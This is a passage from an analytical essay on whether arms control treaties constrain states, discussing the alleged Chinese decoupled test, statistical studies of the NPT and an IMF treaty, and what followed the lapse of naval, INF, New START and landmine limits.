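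This reasoning is partly circular. The yield reaches 200 tons only if there was a cavity, and without one the signal could have come from a small chemical explosion or an earthquake. The collapse theory also conflicts with the two positions in Floyd's statement, which as given are about 60 kilometers apart, much too far for an explosion and the collapse of its cavity. Osugi estimates that they are also more than 100 kilometers from the Lop Nur test site, whereas SWP places the event directly under it. But signals this weak are hard to locate, so the positions may be wrong.

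Independent analysts are more cautious than Washington. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a wave pattern that can be consistent with an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern when only one good station records it. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes its head of seismology as saying "We can't really confirm or deny" a test. The seismologist Ivan Kitov searched the CTBTO's recordings for signals that resembled those of known past events, a method that can find tremors too faint for routine processing. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports 30 small events in the region over three days, and their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one part of the test site from March and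 late June 2020 and saw no significant change, although a test could have taken place elsewhere. Nobody has reported radioactive traces.

The treaty provides for on-site inspections in cases like this, but only once it is in force. The United States therefore cannot demand an inspection of Lop Nur unless it, China and the seven other holdouts ratify. The Biden administration invited Russian and Chinese observers to the US test site, but both governments declined.

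By September 2026 the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year toward an explosive test, though the director of the Arms Control Association believed that the White House was still exploring its options. On 30 September, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, and repeated the charge against China. A week later, news emerged that the American and Chinese governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), China had first raised the idea, and officials had talked about visiting weapons laboratories. Such visits might build some trust, but a laboratory tour would not reveal what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

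### What concealment would prove

DiNanno said the Chinese military had hidden its tests "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments." He offered no evidence of the motive, and nobody has publicly proved that the test took place. If it did, the concealment would still be some evidence of how the norm affects China's behavior.

Decoupling takes a lot of work. By Kitov's estimate, hiding a one-kiloton explosion requires a cavity about 20 meters in radius, and gas may still leak out through cracks in the rock. A government that does this presumably expects an open test to hurt it more, just as governments that used poison gas and denied it presumably expected an admission to hurt them. But the harm need not be shame or the consequences of breaking a promise, because reciprocity alone could give a government reason to hide a test. The American law of 1992 frees the United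 States to test if another state does, so China could have hidden its test simply to avoid prompting a series of American tests, and so gain data while its main rival gained none.

China is also secretive about weapons that no treaty restricts. DiNanno complained in the same speech that it denies the evidence of its new missile silos. Ordinary secrecy explains decoupling less well, however, because a government that only wanted to protect a warhead design would not need to muffle the explosion. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that Chinese scientists may have wanted to learn what another country's decoupled test would look like, in which case they used the cavity to study decoupling rather than to hide a test.

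It is also uncertain whether China would have thought it was breaking a commitment. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States takes it to prohibit any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and the Arms Control Association says that all five established powers share this understanding. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the definition as unsettled. They also think the test could have been an accident. In 1957 an American safety test unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons, more than SWP's estimate for Lop Nur. Chinese officials would have had strong reason to keep quiet about a permitted experiment that went wrong, but an accident would not explain the cavity as easily.

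One pattern supports DiNanno. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed the treaty, and they announced their tests. China and Russia, the two states Washington accuses of testing in secret, both signed. We would expect this if signing makes a test more embarrassing. But new nuclear powers also test to show that they have the bomb, which China no longer needs to do.

Even if China tested in secret, the norm could still have had some effect. China's underground tests in the early 1990s reached hundreds of kilotons, about a thousand times the yield that SWP estimates for 2020. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report, which Liang summarizes, tests below 100 tons are useful for safety work and simple low-yield weapons, and tests of up to one kiloton can help to improve some designs. A full-size hydrogen warhead needs a far larger test. If fear of detection kept China's tests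 that small, the monitoring network limited what China could do even when it violated the norm.

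## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: separating selection from effect

Only eight states have openly tested nuclear weapons, which is too few for statistical analysis. But nearly every state has had to decide whether to join the NPT, and those that joined did so at different times. Many joined within a few years of 1968, France and China waited until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members, and the same state before and after it joined.

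The treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. As the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes it, the five recognized nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament and to help other members with civilian nuclear technology. The other members promised never to seek nuclear weapons and had to open their nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Argentina, which stayed out until the 1990s, called this "the disarmament of the disarmed". Most members had no nuclear weapons to give up, so the treaty's depth depends on how many of them would later have wanted some.

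In 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that there could be 15, 20 or 25 in the 1970s. Today there are nine, as Danny Bressler notes in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. But Kennedy was describing a danger, not estimating what would happen without a treaty, so the gap between his number and the real one doesn't measure the NPT's effect.

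### One hundred imaginary states

Members of the NPT have sought the bomb far less often than non-members, but this is weak evidence that the treaty restrains them, because the same gap could appear if the treaty had no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 states want the bomb, and 40 percent of those 20 will try to build it whether or not they join. If the treaty attracts 75 of the 80 states that don't want the bomb and only 5 of the 20 that do, then 2 of the 80 members and 6 of the 20 non-members will try to build it.

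| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| States that do not want the bomb | 75 | 5 |
| States that want the bomb | 5 | 15 |
| States that try to build it | 2 | 6 |
| Share of all states in the column | 2.5% | 30% |
| Share of those that want the bomb | 40% | 40% |

Non-members are twelve times as likely as members to pursue nuclear weapons, but the difference is due entirely to selection, not to the treaty. It disappears in the last row, which compares only states that started with the same intentions.

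Now suppose the treaty does halve the rate among members that want the bomb, so that one of the five tries to build it instead of two. The share for all members falls from 2.5 to 1.25 percent, which is hardly noticeable beside the 30 percent for non-members. But among states that want the bomb, the rate is 20 percent for members and 40 percent for non-members, so the effect is easy to see.

It is also only one country. With numbers this small, a single government's change of mind could produce the same result by chance.

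In practice, researchers have no list of the states that want the bomb, so they have to rely on signs such as a hostile neighbor or an advanced industry. Suppose those signs pick out 40 states, including all 20 that want the bomb and 20 that do not. If 15 of the states that do not want it have joined the treaty, the 40 states might comprise 20 members, 2 of which pursue the bomb, and 20 non-members, 6 of which do. Non-members then appear three times as likely to pursue the bomb, even if the treaty has no effect. In this example, better data reduce the bias from a factor of twelve to a factor of three but do not remove it.

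### The same problem with money

Political scientists have debated this problem most thoroughly in studies of a monetary rule. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. They cannot formally withdraw the promise, and the IMF does not reward states for accepting it or punish them for refusing. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than comparable non-signatories to impose restrictions. She thought signing put a government's reputation with the markets at stake.

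*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) re-examines Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. But much of the change came before the signature. The share of states with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before they signed, partly because the IMF generally pressed countries to remove their restrictions before signing.

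Simmons had controlled for measurable economic conditions. Von Stein wanted to control for factors that can't be measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Her model has separate equations for whether a state signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. If states that are more likely to sign than the model predicts are also less likely to restrict payments than it predicts, some hidden trait is probably behind both. For signatories, she found a correlation of −0.53 between the unexplained parts of signing and restricting, which is strong evidence of such a trait.

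After von Stein allowed for selection, signing made a country 13 points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens governments, because signing takes effort and political capital that those who don't intend to comply won't spend. Markets can therefore infer from a signature what kind of government they are dealing with.

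Another possible explanation for the early improvement is that governments lifted their restrictions because they planned to sign and wanted a good record beforehand. Von Stein thought this unlikely, partly because restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing. Future signatories had also behaved better than states that never signed, even decades before signing.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They deny that screening is evidence against constraint. If breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, a government that expects to break it has good reason not to sign, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. They would also count the improvement before signature as part of the treaty's effect, to the extent that governments were preparing to join.

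Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections are more damaging to von Stein's estimate. Her signing equation includes a variable marking the years after a state signs. Since only signatories can have such years, the variable predicts membership perfectly, and a model of this type then has no valid solution. Her model assigned 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999 percent. Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model assuming no hidden trait. The estimated effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points in the first year after a restriction, and from 12.9 to 16.4 in the second. Most of the drop from Simmons's original 27 points therefore came from other choices, especially how von Stein handled the passage of time.

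Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same beforehand. They followed 66 countries for the four years before they signed, the year of signing and the year after. The possible partners were 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not sign. Most were poor matches, because on the evidence available beforehand the average signatory had a 43 percent chance of signing, against 2 percent for the average candidate. Simmons and Hopkins required each pair to have the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar chance of signing. They also looked for signs of the political will that von Stein considered unobservable, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the main trade agreement.

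Between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories were matched with a partner, depending on how the researchers filled in missing data. A year after signing, the matched signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their partners. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 3.9 to 43.1 points.

This brings the estimate back close to Simmons's original one, but it too has a weakness. In the first of their matched samples, 66 percent of the signatories still had restrictions in the year before they signed. The IMF rarely let a country sign while its restrictions were in place. Many of these governments must therefore have decided to lift them at about the time they signed, while the matched non-signatories had not. Matching on the previous four years cannot show whether the treaty led to that decision or signing merely followed from it. Simmons and Hopkins accept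 that their method assumes no hidden differences within the pairs.

The two sides agree that states select themselves into treaties. They disagree about how much effect remains after accounting for this, though even von Stein's lower figure is above zero, at least for a year. Both sides had far better data than anyone studying nuclear weapons. The monetary records contain 3,100 yearly observations, more than half of them with restrictions in place, and governments did not usually hide their restrictions.

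### Matching states on the bomb

At least 13 statistical studies before 2016 tested whether NPT membership was related to nuclear proliferation. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire the bomb, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Bressler gives this count in the second part of his study, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, and names two problems that would make such results unstable. There have been very few weapons programs, and because they are secret, historians disagree about when they began and ended, and sometimes about whether they existed. If one researcher decides that a country was only exploring its options in the 1970s and another that it was pursuing a weapon, they may reach different conclusions about the treaty.

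The count comes from Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which makes the most careful attempt to deal with selection. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT from what was known about that state. To help capture what a state wanted before it ratified, they used Lupu's earlier method of inferring a government's general willingness to make commitments from the other treaties it had joined. They then paired a member in a given year with a non-member that was similar in its estimated probability of ratifying and in other respects. This is the comparison in the last row of the table above, with an estimate in place of the unknown intentions.

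In the matched groups, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, a ratio of nearly six to one. Members were also less likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their measure of what states wanted is imperfect. They found that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite strong to overturn their result, which makes it hard to argue that the NPT had no effect. The size of the effect is less certain, because a hidden difference too weak to reverse the finding could still account for a good part of it. In the invented example, an imperfect measure of intentions left a ratio of three to one even though the true effect was zero.

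A government can also be willing to sign treaties in general and still want nuclear weapons. It might join agreements on copyright and endangered species while secretly designing a warhead. Whether a government wants nuclear weapons is the most important variable, but it is hard to observe because governments that do want them have strong reasons to hide it.

Bressler thinks this may make the question impossible to answer with statistics. Some members never wanted the bomb and gave up nothing. Others wanted it but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hindered them. In still others, a government with no nuclear ambitions joined, and a later one regretted it but did not dare to leave. All of them appear in the data as members without a weapons program. Bressler borrows the term for this sort of problem, a "fundamentally unidentified question", from the econometricians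 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. He still regards Fuhrmann and Lupu's result as strong evidence, provided the unmeasured differences are small.

An instrumental variable could help separate selection from effect. It would have to affect whether a state joins the treaty but have no other connection with whether the state seeks the bomb, and nobody has found a convincing one for the NPT. Pressure from a powerful ally usually fails this test because the ally has other ways to keep the state from building a bomb. South Korea, for example, had a secret weapons program when it ratified the treaty in 1975 under pressure from the United States, which was also trying to stop the program directly and had troops in the country. South Korea gave up the attempt within a few years. Its record fits Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding, since a state that wanted the bomb joined and then stopped, but American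 threats might have been enough without the treaty.

South Africa is a simpler example of a misleading correlation. It built six bombs as a non-member, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. A table comparing members with non-members would list its nuclear program under non-members and its restraint under members, even though the government had decided to disarm before joining.

The data are also limited because the treaty has 191 parties, which leaves almost no non-members for comparison. Of the states that have never joined, all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons, and South Sudan is a poor match for Germany or Japan. Most of the useful comparisons therefore date from the 1970s and 1980s, and they provide little evidence about whether the treaty would restrain a member with a modern nuclear industry today.

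### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman and colleagues took a much wider view in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders that they spent ten years on the project, searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

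*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record, and its apparent effects included more child labor, perhaps because repressive governments joined for the diplomatic credit and faced no penalty for ignoring it.

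Very little of this evidence concerns arms, so it is weaker evidence against arms control than it looks. Statisticians have probably studied the NPT more than any other arms treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 such studies, and even if all 13 had qualified for the review, they would have made up only about 6 percent of the 224. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit.

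The method also makes it hard for a treaty like the NPT to score well. To compare results on subjects as different as tariffs and torture, the reviewers converted each one to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Simmons and Hopkins's 24.2 points, with a standard error of about 10, give a Z of about 2.4. The same effect in a sample four times as large would give about 4.8. A high score can therefore reflect a large sample as much as a strong effect. Trade statistics cover thousands of transactions every year, whereas only a few dozen states have ever seriously considered acquiring nuclear weapons.

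The review supports Downs and colleagues' argument that deep cooperation needs a threat of punishment. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature within negotiators' control that seemed to improve results was enforcement, meaning measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

The finding on transparency may conflict less than it appears to with the usual view that inspections are essential to arms control. Neighboring countries have strong reasons to act when inspectors find a hidden enrichment plant, whereas a government's report on its own treatment of prisoners doesn't affect other countries' security, and few will respond to a bad one. The NPT has no penalties of its own, but states have used the IAEA's findings to justify sanctions, above all against Iran.

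Poirier and Hoffman also report larger effects at signature than at ratification or entry into force. They suspect that negotiating and signing a treaty changes governments more than the legal obligation does. The comprehensive test ban is consistent with this, since states observe it although it is not in force. But von Stein's monetary data suggest another explanation, that governments may sign when they have already changed their policy. The improvement would then appear around the date of signature whether or not the treaty contributed to it.

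### How other states' membership matters

The example of 100 states fixes in advance how many want the bomb, but real governments may want it less once their neighbors have promised to do without it. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) argues that states join the NPT when they expect others to reciprocate. He illustrates this with ratification debates in Australia and Switzerland and tests it on the membership records. On his account, the NPT's broad membership helped make a demanding promise acceptable, whereas scholars usually expect a treaty to demand less as it takes in more members.

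Members may also comply because others have done so. Governments are unsure whether other members are complying, and the treaty's record is their best guide. According to Kaplow, each year with few violations makes the next violation less likely, whereas evidence of widespread cheating would encourage more cheating. He finds this pattern in Japan's repeated discussions of whether to build a bomb and in statistics on members' weapons programs.

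If he is right, comparisons between members and non-members can miss part of the treaty's effect. Suppose a state loses interest in the bomb because its rival has joined. Researchers will classify it as unwilling and match it with other unwilling states, so their comparison will leave out the treaty's role in making it unwilling. A state outside the treaty may also feel safer because its rival has joined, which narrows the gap between the two groups. Selection has the opposite result, making the NPT's effect look larger than it is. Nobody knows which bias is greater, though selection is much better documented.

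Kaplow's argument also depends on violations being visible. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all carried out secret nuclear work while they were members, so the treaty did not screen out every state that wanted the bomb. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared sites for years when the 1991 Gulf War, fought over Kuwait, exposed and ended a hidden program that the treaty had not stopped. Iraq had a weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Some experts later thought it might have been less than a year from a test.

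The IAEA had mainly checked that states were using their declared facilities for peaceful purposes. After Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light, it also began looking for undeclared facilities. From 1997 it asked states to accept an Additional Protocol that gave it stronger inspection powers, and by 2021, 133 countries had done so. From 2003, IAEA reports revealed much about Iran's secret program. But the agency largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

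Bressler concludes from this mixed record that the NPT has at least made nuclear weapons harder to build and weapons programs easier to stop. No state is known to have produced a bomb while under the treaty's safeguards. The cases support this modest claim better than they support a ratio of six to one. A government that has to hide its factories from inspectors will usually work more slowly and pay more. Inspections may also have deterred some governments from starting programs.

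### North Korea leaves

North Korea is the only member that has tried to leave the treaty. It joined in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors, but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. The inspectors soon found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave the three months' notice required for withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and new reactors.

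That deal broke down late in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and on 10 January 2003 announced it was leaving the treaty. It claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already given the rest in 1993. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea. It restarted its reactor within weeks and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

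The sequence suggests that something had been holding the program back, since the reactor had stood idle for eight years and started again once the inspectors were gone. But the 1994 agreement had done more than the NPT to freeze the reactor, and the agreement's rewards ended at almost the same time as North Korea's NPT membership. North Korea had also chosen when to leave. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of what the NPT alone had prevented, although it shows that inspections were a serious obstacle to a government determined to build the bomb.

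The reaction of North Korea's neighbors is more useful evidence, because they did not choose when it left the treaty. Japan and South Korea both had the industry to build nuclear weapons, but neither did so after North Korea left or after any of its six nuclear tests. If their membership had rested only on North Korea's restraint, it should have ended. American protection partly explains why they stayed. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the threat from the North grew. Three months later, he reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT, and the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on how it would use its nuclear weapons in a war in Korea.

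## What happened when limits lapsed: warships, missiles, warheads and landmines

If a treaty held its members back, they should start to build, test or deploy what it banned soon after it ends. But governments usually leave a treaty after they have changed their minds about the weapon, as North Korea did with the NPT, so what they build afterwards is weak evidence that the treaty had restrained them. A treaty that expires on a date set years in advance largely avoids this problem. The years before an exit are also useful evidence if the government already wanted the weapon and did without it.

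| Treaty | Limits ended | First open act that the limits would have prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | 31 December 1936 | Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937 |
| INF Treaty | 2 August 2019 | The United States tested a missile on 18 August 2019 |
| New START | 5 February 2026 | None confirmed by December 2026 |
| Landmine ban (five states) | 27 December 2025 to 20 February 2026 | Plans to buy and make mines, but no confirmed production by December 2026 |

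### Battleships, 1922–37

Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 large warships, some of them unfinished, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The treaty they signed with France and Italy the following February came close to his plan. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited each new ship to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, barred the five countries from starting any for ten years. In 1930 the three largest navies extended the pause to the end of 1936.

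The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty partly codified restraint that its signatories already had reason to adopt. Congress was losing interest in the fleet it had ordered in 1916, Britain was in debt, and Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. But the treaty also eliminated ships already under construction, including the battleship *Washington*, which the US Navy sank as a target in 1924 when it was about three-quarters complete. Britain, the United States and Japan began no battleships from 1923 through 1936. They competed instead in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

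Members cheated mainly on weight, which rivals cannot easily judge by looking at a ship. Several Japanese cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. British officials discovered that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* did too when it put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. Italy also began building two battleships in October 1934 that it declared at 35,000 tons but that weighed more than 40,000.

The Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, did not breach the treaty, though it sometimes appears in lists of breaches. Japan laid it down on 4 November 1937, ten months after the limits had lapsed. The naval staff had asked for designs in 1934, while the treaty was in force, but the treaty did not prohibit design work.

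Japan gave the required two years' notice on 29 December 1934. By then it had seized Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations, and officers who resented the naval ratio had gained control of naval policy. The *Yamato* is therefore poor evidence of what Japan would have built in 1925. The years just before the notice are better evidence of whether the limits restrained it. The chief of the naval staff resigned over the 1930 agreement, and Japan was building cruisers and other ships close to the limits, so it wanted a larger navy and could pay for one. It still began no battleships. The United States let its fleet fall to about two-thirds of the strength it was allowed, and Congress authorized building up to the limits only in 1934, so for much of that time the limits were not what held down American shipbuilding.

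Britain had wanted the limits to continue. In March 1936 it signed a weaker successor treaty with the United States and France, which kept the 35,000-ton maximum but dropped the caps on total tonnage. As Germany and Italy rearmed, Britain ordered two battleships that July and laid both down on the first day the old treaty allowed. This is good evidence that the pause in battleship building was holding Britain back by then, although it may have delayed the ships by only a year or two. When Japan refused in 1938 to say how large its new ships were, the three governments raised their maximum to 45,000 tons.

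### Intermediate-range missiles

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. In July 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which officials later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometers, and complained that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

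Sixteen days later the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from a ground launcher in California, and it flew more than 500 kilometers. The test was mostly a demonstration, and it is weak evidence of pent-up demand. The Tomahawk was a naval missile that had been in service for decades, and the launcher was a version of one the Navy already used on its ships (and, as Moscow quickly noted, of the kind installed in Romania). The Army first sent a Tomahawk-capable battery abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines, nearly five years after the treaty ended.

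The Army had no such weapon ready because the treaty had kept it from fielding one for three decades. It sent the battery to the Pacific because China, which never joined the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. American commanders in the region had complained about this well before 2019. As with missile defenses in the 1990s, the United States wanted a weapon for some years but went without it, and the treaty is the most likely reason.

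The exit test is hard to apply to Russia, which, according to the United States, had broken the treaty long before it ended. But the breach was limited. Press reports in early 2019 put the 9M729 force at four battalions, whereas the Soviet Union had given up more than 1,800 missiles. Russia may therefore have been in breach and restrained at the same time. It had also tested another missile, the RS-26, at slightly more than 5,500 kilometers so that it would count as intercontinental and escape the ban.

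After the treaty ended, Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did. In November 2024 Russia fired a new one, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said it was based on the RS-26. Russia formally dropped its moratorium in August 2025, citing American deployments, and announced at the end of that year that the Oreshnik was in service in Belarus. Ukrainian officials say Russia has also fired the 9M729 at Ukraine. A state at war would probably have wanted these missiles with or without a treaty, but under a treaty it might have fielded fewer of them or hidden them for longer.

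### Warheads after New START

New START is a cleaner test because neither government picked when it ended. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. Washington and Moscow extended it in 2021. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the warhead limit about 30 percent below the ceiling in a 2002 agreement.

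The treaty also broke down in stages, which helps separate the effect of inspections from the effect of the limits. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits.

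If inspections alone had kept Russia within the limits, its force should have grown after 2020. American officials found no large-scale activity above the limits, though they thought Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries, so the finding is much firmer for launchers than for warheads. The State Department said it could not confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit.

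In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed a six-month informal understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed and American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. By August the two governments were holding no talks on the subject, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

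Nobody outside the two governments has had a reliable count of deployed warheads since then. The last figures they exchanged, from September 2022, were 1,420 for the United States and 1,549 for Russia. In 2025, before the treaty expired, Hans Kristensen and colleagues estimated that each country had about 1,700 long-range warheads deployed. Their estimates are higher mainly because they include weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas New START counted each bomber as one warhead. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) gives 659 American and 540 Russian launchers, also from September 2022, and treats both countries as still under 700.

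The end of the limits has made little visible difference so far. This is consistent with the view that the treaty merely codified restraint, but only ten months have passed, and most ways of adding warheads are slow. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, though this would take many months because each boat has to return to port. Doubling the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles would take years. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The quickest option for either side is to load more weapons onto bombers, which could take days or weeks, but the treaty's counting rule never prevented this, so it would be weak evidence that the treaty had restrained them.

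American submarines offer better evidence. To comply with New START, the Navy disabled four of the missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to convert them back after 1 March 2026. At the current average of four or five warheads per missile, the 56 tubes could add roughly 220 to 280 warheads. Congress would hardly have paid to reopen tubes that the Navy would have closed without the treaty. But the demand for them may be recent. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official who spoke to Dumbacher (2026) for *Nukes Without Limits?*, favors a modest increase in warheads because China's growing force gives American planners more targets.

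The loss of inspections could also slowly increase the number of weapons. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in the New START talks, told Dumbacher that intelligence estimates will now become less precise and that commanders will probably ask for more weapons to be safe. Any such requests would appear in budgets before the arsenal grew.

Lewis suggests that the United States, Russia and China each promise to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers. He puts China at about 492, or 642 if it filled every silo. All three are already under the limit, so the promise would at first only codify current practice, and would restrain a country only if it later wanted to exceed 700. The promise would need no inspectors. In 2009, when START I was about to expire, Washington proposed a similar political pledge, and Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty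 could admit foreign inspectors.

### Landmines on Russia's border

The 1997 landmine ban prohibits members from using, making, keeping or transferring antipersonnel mines. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). Each had to wait six months before leaving. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it.

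Finland is the most revealing of the five because it joined reluctantly. It stayed out until 2012, largely because its army wanted mines for a long land border, and by 2015 it had destroyed more than a million of them. In October 2026 its armed forces were planning to buy a million, for about €100 million. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Finland is moving to make them at home. Finland gave up a stock that its army valued and now wants to replace nearly all of it, which makes it one of the closest fits for the exit test.

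The same confound appears in Finland's case. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish defense research agency FOI, examines why Finland could once do without mines and later decided it could not. It attributes the change mainly to a new view of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine, but also to political changes in Finland and the United States and to Finland's population and economy. Finnish leaders in 2012 thought mines less necessary than their successors did in 2025, which explains why Finland left the treaty. It does not explain why Finland had no mines when the war began, since an army outside the treaty would probably have kept at least some of its million mines in storage.

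The treaty therefore still affects Finland's defenses after Finland has left it. The Moscow Times' Russian service reports that the new stock of mines should be complete by 2028, while the Russian state agency Sputnik reports that production will start that year. Either way, Finland will have spent at least two years outside the treaty without a full stock. This is a mild form of lock-in, since rebuilding is slow but affordable at about €100 a mine.

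Poland's record looks more like codification at first. It told the UN in 1995 that it had stopped making antipersonnel mines in the mid-1980s, a decade before the treaty existed, according to The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for ‘East Shield’ amid Russian threat*. It joined the treaty in 2013 and scrapped its remaining stocks. On the day Poland left the treaty, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would soon be able to mine its eastern frontier within 48 hours, Polskie Radio reported. Russian forces have used about 1,500 mines to secure a square kilometer of front. At that density, a strip one kilometer wide along Poland's 800-kilometer border would require 1.2 million. Belma, a state-owned manufacturer, expects Poland to need 5 to 6 million mines of all types. But in July 2026 officials were still consulting companies about who should supply the antipersonnel mines, according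 to GeekWeek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają*.

Lithuania also planned to start production, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), which does not list Estonia or Latvia among the states with such plans. None of the five is known to have laid mines since leaving. Finland has said it will keep its mines in storage in peacetime.

Stigma did not keep these governments in the treaty. The other members expressed "regret", which several Latin American states and New Zealand thought too weak. Amnesty International's *The ghost of a century past* criticizes the European Union, which had championed the ban for decades, for refusing to condemn its own members. Still, Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 162 states that remain in the treaty, and all the states known to have left border Russia.

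The United States, which had no treaty binding its landmine policy, changed direction three times while Finland stayed in the treaty. President Obama's near-ban of 2014 lasted until the first Trump administration relaxed it in 2020. President Biden restored most of it in 2022, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's version in a memo on 2 December 2025. Finland had no comparable reason to change course before 2022, so the threat it faced explains part of the difference. But Finland gave notice only after more than three years of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, which suggests that membership made its policy harder to reverse.

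### Why leave openly?

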